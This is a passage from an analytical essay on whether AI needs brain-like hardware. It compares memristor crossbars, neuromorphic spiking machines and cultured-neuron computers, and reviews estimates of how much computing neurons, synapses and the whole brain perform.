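In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) draws on physics and neuroscience, his fields at Stanford, to make the opposing case. He accepts that AI has superhuman strengths but argues that brains remain far ahead in three respects. Language models train on about ten trillion words, while a person hears or reads about a hundred million, five orders of magnitude fewer. Training a model can take tens of megawatts, six orders of magnitude more than the brain's 20 watts. Machines also make egregious mistakes that no person would, such as misclassifying a picture after changes too small for a person to see.

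Ganguli thinks the waste of energy may come from digital computing itself. In a digital chip, every intermediate step must be fast and reliable, and thermodynamics dictates that both speed and reliability require energy. In a brain, molecules drift and synapses fail, but the final result is good enough. He wants engineers to rethink everything "from electrons to algorithms" and build slow, noisy, analogue devices that are reliable only as a whole.

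His energy figure compares the power needed to train a model with the power needed to run one brain, but training happens once and serves everyone who later uses a copy. The joules per word show that a model shared by many users can use less energy than a person once it is trained. The gap does apply to a machine that must learn by itself on its own power supply.

The data gap is harder to dismiss, but Kokotajlo's essay anticipated it. He replied that aeroplanes work, even though a bird as wasteful as one would soon die. For the data gap to justify expecting a long wait, someone has to show that machines need to learn from as little data as people do. Kokotajlo sketched an argument that they might. A machine that runs a company or leads an army can't rehearse a million times, and by the time it has learned from its mistakes, circumstances have changed. He thought this was a good argument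 but wasn't persuaded by it.

Ganguli calls the ability to reach far beyond one's experience, as physicists did between Newton and Einstein, "uniquely human". The Riemann proof now makes that claim look too strong, because no mathematician had found the proof before and so it was not in any training data. But mathematics suits machines unusually well because, as Ganguli explains, a model can guess a step, have a program check it, and try again any number of times. Kokotajlo's sketch is most convincing for work in companies and armies, which have no such checker, and a proof in Lean does little to answer it there.

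### What would settle the matter

A simple experiment could settle some of the disagreement. Kelly and colleagues' test would be much more informative if people also took the sixteen-fold version. If they scored well above 92 per cent, the best model's result, consistency would be a real human advantage. If they scored below it, the complaint that machines are unreliable would be much weaker, at least for questions of this sort.

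Vision will take longer to judge. If visual errors keep shrinking as developers train new models for the same kinds of chips, the hardware was not the cause. If progress stalls for several generations while more computing keeps improving other abilities, the case for different hardware will be worth taking seriously.

The hardest test would be to have a machine work alone for months in unfamiliar places, with no network link and about 20 watts for all its computing. It would have to do varied physical work and learn from its mistakes as a new human worker does. If a machine with ordinary chips passed, functional parity would not depend on device parity, even where brains have their greatest advantage. If it failed, that alone would not prove that engineers must copy neurons, since the model or the training might be at fault. The failure would support the case for brain-like parts only if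 a machine built from them could then do the same work on 20 watts.

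## The view that engineers should copy nerve cells or grow them

Engineers who want brain-like parts can either make circuits that imitate neurons and synapses or grow real neurons and connect them to a computer. Supporters of either route usually think AI has gained a lot from the study of brains and will gain more. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, argues that most breakthroughs in AI took something from the brain. Image-recognition networks, for example, copied their layers from the visual system. Etter acknowledges that many attempts to borrow from the brain have failed, and suggests that the failures often reflect a poor understanding of how brains compute.

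That may be true, but it would excuse any failure. Etter also explains that backpropagation, the method that trains today's networks, is a poor match for biology. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. In the brain, this would require error signals to travel backwards through connections that generally run in one direction. Backpropagation is still the best method available. The history therefore supports borrowing ideas from the brain selectively, but gives little reason to copy its parts.

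The better argument for copying the parts is that synapses don't use energy to fetch weights. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, describes how neuromorphic designers try to do the same by putting memory and processing close together, representing information mostly as zeros, and calculating only when something happens.

### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

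A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. One common type is a thin oxide film between two metal contacts. A strong voltage pulse moves oxygen atoms out of place and leaves a narrow conducting path through the film, which lowers its resistance. A strong pulse in the opposite direction breaks the path and raises the resistance again. Carefully chosen pulses can set values in between. The film keeps its resistance when the power is off, and a weak voltage can measure it without changing it, so the device can store a connection strength.

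Engineers usually describe that strength as a conductance, which is one divided by the resistance. To use many memristors together, they build a crossbar, in which one set of parallel wires (the rows) crosses over another (the columns), with a memristor at every crossing. The inputs are voltages on the rows. Each memristor multiplies the voltage by its conductance to produce a current (Ohm's law), and each column adds up the currents that flow into it (Kirchhoff's current law).

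Here is a grid with two rows and two columns. The conductances are in microsiemens, and one volt drives one microamp through one microsiemens.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 10 | 20 |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 30 | 5 |

If the columns are at zero volts, the currents that come out of them are

Column A: 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 microamps

Column B: 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 microamps

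All four multiplications and both additions happen at once, and no weight has to move. A grid with a thousand rows and a thousand columns would also do its million multiplications in one step.

The answers are only approximate, because memristors don't settle at exactly the intended values and the wires have some resistance. Most designs also need circuits to turn digital numbers into voltages and to turn the resulting currents back into numbers, and these circuits can use up much of the saving. In *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) name unreliable components, especially memristors, as a bottleneck for neuromorphic hardware.

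Storing and computing in the same place can still bring large gains on a suitable task. In July 2026, a team at Peking University announced a chip that does both in a single memory array and models complex brain structures in real time. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports the result. The 478-fold speedup is the best case, and the comparison was with Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

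### Working only when a spike arrives

Spiking chips save energy in another way. For each neuron, the chip keeps a running total that represents the cell's voltage. When a spike arrives, the chip looks up the strength of the connection that carried it and adds that to the total. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and the total resets. Until the next spike arrives, that part of the chip does almost nothing. The simplest designs also avoid multiplication, because a spike is either present or absent.

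The reduction in computation could be very large at the brain's firing rates. An average human neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second through its 6,000 synapses. A chip that recalculated all 6,000 inputs a thousand times a second would do six million operations a second, about 1,400 times the number of signals.

But the saving shrinks as more of the network becomes active, and conventional AI models keep much of theirs active. Intel reports that Hala Point, its largest neuromorphic machine, performs up to 15 trillion operations per joule on a conventional type of network. According to the small print, however, engineers had removed nine in ten of the network's connections, only a tenth of its neurons were active, and the input was random noise. The test measures how efficiently the machine runs a very sparse network, but not whether such a network can do anything useful.

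Intel got this result without batching, so neuromorphic hardware has the most to offer machines that work alone. Products already on sale serve such machines. Riaz describes cameras whose pixels respond only when the scene changes, which satellite operators use to track objects and debris, and a low-power processor that the Australian company BrainChip sells for cameras and sensors. Riaz expects such chips to work alongside conventional processors, not replace them.

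### The largest machines

Hala Point, which Intel announced in April 2024, has 1,152 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Darwin Monkey has 960 chips, according to Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) also gives Darwin Monkey's total number of synapses.

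| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | 2,000 watts in typical use |
| Human brain | 86 billion | about 500 trillion | about 6,000 | 20 watts |

A third machine, SpiNNcloud in Dresden, can simulate more neurons than either. Vogginger (2025) puts its capacity at up to five billion neurons in real time in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*. It began operating in April 2025 with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips and more than five million processor cores (TU Dresden, *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems*, 2025). In June 2026, the university still called it the world's largest supercomputer of its kind (TU Dresden, *Dresden Science Night 2026*, 2026).

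These machines also use time-multiplexing, so none has a separate circuit for each neuron. Each core in Dresden would have to simulate almost a thousand neurons in turn, and each of Hala Point's neuromorphic cores handles about 8,000. Intel says Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons at 20 times the speed of a human brain.

Neuron counts overstate how close the machines are to a brain. Darwin Monkey has more than 2 per cent of the human number of neurons but only about 0.02 per cent of the synapses. Both machines in the table roughly match Wilczek's estimate of a hundred connections per unit in semiconductor technology. Matching even the lowest estimate for the brain, 10^14 synapses, would take about 780 Hala Points, which together could draw two megawatts.

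### From a hundred synapses to 10^14

Other researchers are looking for a single part that behaves like a neuron or a synapse. One result is the Singapore transistor described earlier, which has the great advantage of being a standard silicon component. Other groups use new materials. Chang-Hyun Kim's group at the University of Ottawa reviewed many of these materials and argues that circuits made from them could work faster than mainstream chips, use a fraction of the energy, and often cost less.

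One example from October 2026 is a flexible sheet with a 10 × 10 grid of artificial synapses. Uko (2026), in *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins*, reports that the sheet's makers printed it from liquid ink at room temperature, that the synapses switch within nanoseconds, and that a six-minute treatment dissolves the sheet. Printing at room temperature could make such parts much easier to produce than chips made in a clean room.

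But 10^14 synapses is a trillion times as many as 100, which is about 40 doublings. Some of those doublings would come quickly if chip factories could adopt the material, since they already make memory cells by the billion. Rare faults are a harder problem, because a small array can't reveal them. If one device in a thousand is defective, an array of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no defects, while a system of 10^14 would contain a hundred billion. A good design might tolerate many faults, as a brain does, but engineers would have to test far more than 100 devices to show that.

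The wiring also changes with size. A 10 × 10 grid needs only 20 wires. A single grid of 10^14 synapses would need 20 million, each crossing ten million devices, and the signal would fade long before it reached the end. Engineers would have to divide the system into a vast number of small grids and route signals between them, which is much of what axons do in a brain. A demonstration of one small grid doesn't address this routing problem.

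### How a computer communicates with living neurons

Growing neurons avoids the problem of making synapses, because the cells make their own. Researchers have been connecting cultured neurons to computers for decades. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces the work back to Steve Potter and colleagues, who used a dish of neurons to control a simulated animal. It also describes a later culture that controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected human neurons to the video game Pong in a system called DishBrain. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reports that the neurons adapted within minutes. Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, later developed the CL1, which *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) calls the first commercially available system of its type.

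*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and Honda, describes the method in detail. The researchers turned human stem cells into neurons, froze them, and later placed about 200,000 on a chip with 60 electrodes. The cells had another 60 days to mature and form connections. Each culture then had to find food in a simulated room, a six-by-six grid, by following a smell.

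The computer signaled where the smell was strongest by varying the rate of electrical pulses it sent to the culture. With one of the best settings, four pulses a second meant left, 22 meant straight ahead, and 40 meant right or behind. All the pulses went to the same group of electrodes, so their position carried no information about direction.

To read the response, the computer counted spikes in three other regions of the chip, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The region with the highest count relative to its usual activity determined the move.

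The culture received five regular bursts of pulses after each good move and pulses at random times and places after each bad one. This method, which doesn't require the neurons to feel anything, is based on the free energy principle, a theory that groups of neurons change in ways that make their input more predictable. On that theory, regular pulses should strengthen the culture's last response, and random ones should push it to respond differently.

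### What the cultures have learned

Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings on 26 cultures, over some 4,000 hours, and found 12 that reliably led to learning. In the best 1 per cent of cases, cultures chose the correct move 39 per cent of the time in their first round and 53 per cent in their fifth. Guessing would give 33 per cent. A chip with fluid but no cells scored under 10 per cent and barely improved. When the team replayed the recordings with the three regions assigned to the wrong moves, the average fell slightly instead of rising.

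These controls make it hard to attribute the results to the electronics. But the team picked the best cases by their scores, so some of the improvement is probably luck. In the best 10 per cent, correct moves rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Replaying the same recordings doesn't remove this bias, because the team chose those recordings for doing well with the true assignment. The better evidence is that settings the team found with one set of cultures also produced learning in others. The learning was modest and consisted mostly of going forward at the right moments.

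Zhou and colleagues also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns by trial and error. Given the same 150 moves, the cultures scored 18 to 25 per cent higher, and the program needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. That suggests living neurons can learn from less experience, which is one of the advantages Ganguli claims for brains. But 150 moves is very few for a program that starts from random weights, and the task hardly requires learning, since someone could program a machine to turn towards the smell. A culture also took 15 to 30 minutes to make the 150 moves, while an ordinary computer could run hundreds of extra rounds in seconds.

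An independent test gave mixed results. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) worked from Dresden, using a CL1 in Melbourne over the internet. They converted handwritten zeros and ones into pulses and trained a program to identify each digit from the spikes that followed. In their best session, the program was right 95.6 per cent of the time, but it had already reached 91.9 per cent before the culture received any feedback, so the culture's learning added at most a few points. With other ways of encoding the images, results were worse after feedback. With four kinds of symbol instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent, about twice what guessing would give. These results all came from a single culture, and they plan to repeat the test with others.

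Some groups use organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of cells that develop some of the structure of a brain. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues had organoids grown from animal cells balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. A coaching program stimulated selected neurons whenever performance slipped. Broken House Company's *Brain organoids learn to play a video game* (2026) reports a success rate of 46 per cent with this coaching and 4.5 per cent with random stimulation. The program deserves some of the credit because it worked out what to stimulate. *Lab-Grown Brain Cells Just Passed a Classic AI Test* (2026) reports that the effect also wore off. Robbins told UC Santa Cruz (2026) that the group wants to understand how neurons adapt and how disease affects learning, and neither aim requires an organoid to be a good computer.

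### Lifespan and life support

The cells need a temperature of 37 °C, a controlled level of carbon dioxide and regular changes of the fluid that feeds them. In the Cortical Labs study, a pump changed the fluid for one group of cultures, and people changed it by hand every day for the other three. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) report in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* that FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out organoids over the internet, keeps some alive for more than 100 days. A culture that takes two months to mature and survives for a few more has little time for work, and its training is lost when it dies.

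Performance can also fall before then. In Schottlender and colleagues' later sessions, activity concentrated in one small part of the chip, and the results got worse.

In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners showed a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore and presented it as a way to reduce the power AI needs. The rack contains 16 million neurons, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), or 800,000 per unit. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, notes that the announcement gave no energy figures, though the company puts each unit at about 25 watts. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts across 67 units over two days.

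A CL1 therefore draws slightly more power than a human brain and has about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons. It uses about 28 microwatts per neuron, compared with about 2 for Hala Point at full power. Hala Point's neurons are much simpler, so this comparison doesn't prove that Hala Point computes more efficiently, but it does weaken the claim that living neurons already save power.

Nearly all of the CL1's power goes to the equipment around the cells. If cultured neurons use as much power as neurons in a brain, 800,000 of them need only about 0.2 milliwatts. Larger cultures could share the same heater, pump and electronics, which would sharply reduce the power per neuron. A large enough reduction would depend on keeping much bigger cultures alive, which nobody has done in a working computer.

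### Borrowing neurons instead of making them

A grown neuron matches a biological neuron because it is one. Critics can fairly object that the CL1 therefore provides no evidence about whether engineers can make a part as good as a nerve cell, since its neurons were grown rather than built. Patel and colleagues, some of whom work at Cortical Labs, agree that current technology can't reproduce the cellular mechanisms and synaptic interactions of living networks. Using cells also means giving up silicon's speed and easy copying.

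Supporters can reply that users care what a computer does, not who designed its parts. Cells are already small and efficient, change with use, and multiply without a factory, so it makes sense to use them now instead of waiting decades for an imitation. Wilczek's predictions for 2115 allow for this use of cells. Other researchers have taken the same approach to build xenobots, tiny moving machines made of frog cells.

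The reply is convincing about individual cells, but a brain's abilities also depend on how its cells are arranged. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that cultures don't fully reproduce the brain's organisation into modules and levels. Cultures can also exchange very little information with the computer. With 60 usable electrodes for 200,000 to 800,000 neurons, each electrode serves thousands of cells, so most of the culture's activity never reaches the computer.

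Human tissue also raises the concern, which a memristor does not, that a large enough culture might become conscious. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, says in *Biocomputing* that the experiments are still far from anything relevant to ethicists, though an ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings. But the tissue would have to become more complex to compete with silicon, and the concern would then be much harder to dismiss. That could slow this route down just when it starts to work.

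## How much computing one neuron and one synapse do

A spiking machine such as Hala Point models a neuron as a running total that triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. If real neurons do little more than that, engineers can already copy the cell and mainly lack the connections. But if one neuron computes as much as a thousand such units, comparisons based on counting neurons understate the brain's computing power about a thousandfold. Estimates of that power differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, largely because researchers disagree about how much computing each neuron and synapse does.

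### Thresholds in the branches

Much of what dendrites do beyond carrying signals to the cell body depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel that lets current into the cell at excitatory synapses. At the neuron's resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the channel, so neurotransmitter alone cannot open it fully. If several neighbouring synapses are active within some tens of milliseconds, they raise the local voltage, which pushes the magnesium out. More current then flows, which raises the voltage further. If enough synapses are active, the dendritic branch produces a large local response called an NMDA spike.

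Modellers describe the plug with a formula for *B*, the fraction of the channel's full conductance that is available:

*B* = 1 / (1 + [Mg] × e^(−γ*V*) / 3.57)

Here *V* is the local voltage in millivolts, [Mg] is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre, and γ sets how steeply the channel responds to voltage. With magnesium at one millimole per litre and a standard γ of 0.062, *B* is about 4 per cent at −70 millivolts and 36 per cent at −30. The same signal can therefore have a much larger effect if neighbouring synapses have just been active and raised the local voltage.

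Each dendritic branch can have its own threshold. *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* describes two stages of processing, one within the branches and one at the cell body, where their currents meet. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's output. The review also describes dendrites that respond most strongly to an input just at their threshold and less to a stronger one. Such a branch can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which is impossible for a single unit that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, whatever the weights.

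### A deep network for one rat neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate a whole neuron. They fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. When they did the same with the running-total neuron that spiking chips use, one artificial unit was enough.

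Modeling the rat neuron took a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units. This kind of network calculates each output from a window of recent inputs. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the journal version, gives a range of five to eight layers. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

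The result became widely known as a ratio of about 1,000 artificial neurons to one real one, the figure given in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* London warned at the time that this did not make a real neuron 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, and that a cleverer design might need fewer layers. His team had tried many designs, and most had failed.

### The Functional Complexity Index

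Later work from the same group kept the artificial network's design fixed and measured how well it imitated different neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues modelled 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint from around the end of 2024 that was published in PNAS in July 2026. They ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each neuron, with random signals arriving all over the dendrites, and adjusted the input so that every neuron fired about once a second. They then trained a network with three layers of 128 units on 10,000 of the simulations and tested it on others it had not seen.

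Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve. Pick one millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it did not. The AUC is the probability that the network rated a spike as more likely in the first, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) converts this into a score that rises as the imitation gets worse:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

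An AUC of 0.999 gives a score of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives a score of 1. The rat neurons averaged 0.2244 and the human ones 0.3803. The individual scores in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data release for the journal paper, give these averages for the layers of the cortex, with three neurons of each species per layer:

| Cortical layer | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.210 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 |
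| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 |

The species did not overlap. The highest rat score was 0.2510 and the lowest human score 0.3146.

Aizenbud and colleagues found causes in both the shape of the cells and their synapses. Of 58 measurements of shape, the dendrites' total surface area predicted the score best and accounted for 74 per cent of the variation. The number of branches that split again accounted for only 29 per cent. In a large dendritic tree, distant parts affect one another less, so each can process its inputs partly on its own.

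The team gave all 24 cells rat synapses to separate the effect of the synapses. The gap between the species shrank but did not disappear. The modelled human synapses conduct more current than the rat ones, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Changing either property alone raised the scores slightly, while changing both raised them a great deal. On one modelled human branch, the response turned sharply upwards at about 35 active human synapses. With rat synapses, the response was still close to a straight line at nearly 50.

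### What the scores can support

AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence...*, a university press release, describes human neurons as significantly more complex than those of "other mammals" and suggests that such cells might, for example, tell cats from dogs. The researchers compared human neurons only with those of rats, and the index doesn't measure a neuron's performance on any task.

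The difference is also smaller than it sounds. The formula implies an average AUC of about 0.997 for rat neurons and 0.994 for human neurons, so the network misjudged roughly three pairs of milliseconds in a thousand for rats and six in a thousand for humans. It scored above 0.991 on every neuron, which is about what the seven-layer network achieved on the earlier rat cell. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because the newer models leave out the ion channels that make dendrites electrically active. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) lists this omission among the study's limitations.

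A network can also have a high AUC and still predict spikes badly. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If a network wrongly predicted a spike in only half a per cent of those, it would predict about five false spikes for every real one. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) found that this type of measure did not detect the effect of spikes in the dendrites of a simulated neuron, even though other measures showed that those spikes strongly affected when the cell fired.

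The ranking of human neurons above rat neurons is more certain than the size of the gap. Aizenbud and colleagues got much the same order with networks of two and seven layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review that covers this work, shows that one human neuron was harder to imitate than a rat neuron at every network depth tried. An older index, from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, also ranks human neurons above rodent ones. It doesn't use an imitating network, but counts how many NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without their interfering with one another.

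But both methods depend on assumptions about human synapses. All 12 human cells in the newer study had the same synaptic properties, so if those are wrong, all 12 scores are wrong in the same direction. Aizenbud's team cites a dissenting 2022 study, in which Testa-Silva and colleagues measured human dendrites and found that they need a lot of input to produce an NMDA spike.

### The same neuron with far fewer numbers

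London's caution about the size of the network was justified. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated rat neuron with the ELM neuron, a unit whose memory is a small set of values that fade at different speeds. Every millisecond, a small network uses the faded values and the new inputs to update the memory. A convolutional network has no such memory, so it has to work from a window of past inputs every time.

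A more efficient version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs along short stretches of dendrite, then combines the results nonlinearly. Its predictions got worse when the researchers ignored which inputs were neighbours, so a synapse's position on the dendritic tree matters.

All the imitators in this table predicted the rat neuron's spikes about equally well. The last column assumes one imitator for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, with each imitator using each of its adjustable numbers once a millisecond.

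| Imitator | Adjustable numbers | Operations per second for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 2 × 10^20 |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | 4 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 8 × 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1 × 10^17 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 9 × 10^16 |

The estimate for the cortex falls by a factor of nearly 2,000, although the neuron is the same. The size of a model that imitates a neuron is therefore only an upper limit on the computing the neuron requires, and a smaller model may lower that limit again. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, so even a plain weighted sum would need 1,278 numbers. The smallest Branch-ELM needs about four times as many. This suggests that this cell's dendrites add a modest amount of computing to what a simple artificial neuron does.

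Most of what remains in the last column comes from recalculating everything a thousand times a second. That alone can require about 1,400 operations per signal, as in the figures for spiking chips. A real dendrite's voltage changes continuously, but a machine may be able to skip most of the steps in which little happens.

The answer also depends on how accurate the imitation must be. Kim and colleagues simulated a neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that two layers of simple subunits explained 96 per cent of the variation in its voltage below the firing threshold. But those subunits did badly on the brief jumps that sodium channels in the dendrites produce. More elaborate subunits with their own dynamics more than doubled the accuracy for these jumps, but still explained less than 70 per cent of the variation. Although the jumps are small, they have a disproportionate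 influence on the timing of spikes. If the brain relies on precise timing, an imitation that needs little computing might predict the average voltage well and still get important timing wrong.

All of these studies compare one model with another. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that nobody could record the full relation between a real neuron's inputs and its output, and that real neurons might be more complex than the simulations. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) partly closes this gap by checking an imitator against recordings from human cortex. Near the firing threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers a spike and sometimes does not, so this imitator learns the range of possible responses rather than a single one. Its input is one electric current, not thousands of separate synaptic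 signals, so the comparison doesn't test what the dendrites do.

### Whether the complexity is useful

Something can be hard to imitate without doing useful computation. A good random number generator, for example, is unpredictable but doesn't help with tasks such as recognising faces. When the 2021 study appeared, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called it an open question whether networks would gain anything from more complex units.

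*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tested this by building networks of ELM neurons. The networks had the same total number of adjustable parameters, but ranged from many simple neurons to a few complex ones. The tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. On both, networks with neurons of intermediate complexity did best.

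For the text, the best design under one limit on adjustable numbers had 512 units with 15 memory values each. Under a limit four times as large, it had 1,024 units with 25 each. Imitating the rat neuron had taken between 10 and 20 memory values. The similarity is weak evidence that a cortical neuron's complexity is useful and not just an accident of its biology, because the best complexity changes with network size. Spieler and colleagues also limited adjustable numbers, whereas a brain has to economise on energy and space, and they trained the networks by a method that brains are unlikely to use.

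In the same experiments, adding more units improved performance even when each unit stayed the same. Engineers with cheap transistors can therefore make up for simple neurons by using more of them, with some loss of efficiency. That could be enough for functional parity, but for device parity, each part would still have to do its own dendritic processing.

### Bits in a synapse

A larger dendritic spine usually means a stronger synapse, so researchers can estimate how precisely the brain sets synaptic strength by measuring spines. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus. In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had carried the same signals to the same cell, so any difference in their size gave a rough measure of how imprecisely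 the brain sets synapse size.

The sizes in each pair typically varied by only about 8 per cent, while spines in the whole block ranged over a factor of about 60. Dividing that range on a logarithmic scale into steps roughly twice as wide as the variation within pairs gives about 25 sizes. Bartol's team calculated 26. Specifying one of 26 equally likely sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

Later estimates vary more than a figure given to one decimal place would suggest. Samavat and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, used a different calculation for the same region and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. In another part of the hippocampus, Bromer and colleagues (2018) found 2.7 bits, which rose to 3.7 after they stimulated the cells strongly enough to strengthen their synapses (*Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate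 gyrus synapses*).

*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald et al., 2022) suggests an even lower figure. Dorkenwald and colleagues examined pairs of synapses between the same two cells in mouse cortex. The synapses in each pair matched closely in whether they belonged to a large or a small group, but not in their finer variation in size. If only the shared part records the cells' experience, these synapses store about one bit each.

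These figures all describe size, which is an indirect measure of strength, and chance also affects how much transmitter a synapse releases each time. But they give no reason to think that a synapse needs high-precision arithmetic. Developers already run AI models with 4-bit weights, so one low-precision multiplication and addition per signal is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much computing a synapse does.

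### From one synapse to the whole brain

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, includes an estimate that multiplies three quantities: the number of synapses, the signals each carries per second, and the operations each signal requires. The ends of the range are

Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 operation = 10^13 operations per second

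High: 10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 operations = 10^17 operations per second

The number of operations allowed per signal accounts for a factor of 100, as much as the other two quantities together. One operation is enough if a signal only adds a weight to a total, while a hundred would leave room for effects that change over time within the synapse and the dendrite. At one operation per signal, the earlier figures for the human brain, 500 trillion synapses at 0.7 signals a second, give 3.5 × 10^14 operations per second.

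The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina instead of counting synapses. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's circuits, so matching it would take about 10^14 operations a second. An earlier version of the argument, in 1988, gave 10^13. His method assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing as the same amount of retina, which may not be true. But because it starts from a task the retina performs, it leaves out any complexity in the cells that the task does not need.

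An H100 processor can do roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Carlsmith's range is therefore equivalent to between 0.01 and 100 H100s. Using the original imitation of the rat neuron would require about 200,000 H100s for the cortex alone. These comparisons cover arithmetic but not memory.

Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10 per cent chance it would take more than 10^21. The smaller neuron models make the highest estimates harder to defend, because they remove most of the reason for assuming that each neuron needs millions of operations every millisecond. They don't rule out 10^17, which is close to what it would take to run even the Branch-ELM for every neuron in the brain, updating every millisecond.

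### Imitating a living neuron

Repeating the imitation with living human neurons instead of simulated ones would narrow the range. Surgeons sometimes remove healthy cortex to reach a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures, and researchers can keep slices of it alive for a while. Researchers can also use a laser to release neurotransmitter at chosen spines while an electrode records the voltage in the cell body. So far they have done this with small groups of spines, but the experiment would need hundreds or thousands, activated in patterns like those in a working brain.

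The researchers would play each pattern several times to measure how consistently the neuron responds, since no imitator can predict the part of the response that is due to chance. They would then look for the smallest imitator that predicts the response to new patterns as well as the neuron's consistency allows. They should score it on the timing of individual spikes as well as on AUC. If a few thousand adjustable numbers were enough, estimates far above 10^17 would lose most of their support. If the best designs still needed millions, the estimate for the cortex would move back towards 10^20.

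A second stage would measure how much of that behaviour matters. The researchers would build networks from the successful imitator, simplify the units step by step, and retrain the networks after each step on tasks that brains do well. If performance held up until each unit was little more than a weighted sum, engineers could leave out most of the dendritic detail and aim for about 10^14 or 10^15 operations a second. If performance fell early and adding more simple units did not restore it, they would have to build that detail into each device.

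## Density, wiring and energy in chips and in brain tissue

To reach device parity, an artificial neuron must do as much computing as a biological neuron, however much that turns out to be, in the same space and on the same power. Silicon already stores far more per cubic micrometre than brain tissue does, and its energy use per operation is getting close to the brain's, but it is furthest behind on wiring.

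### The area of a neuron and a synapse

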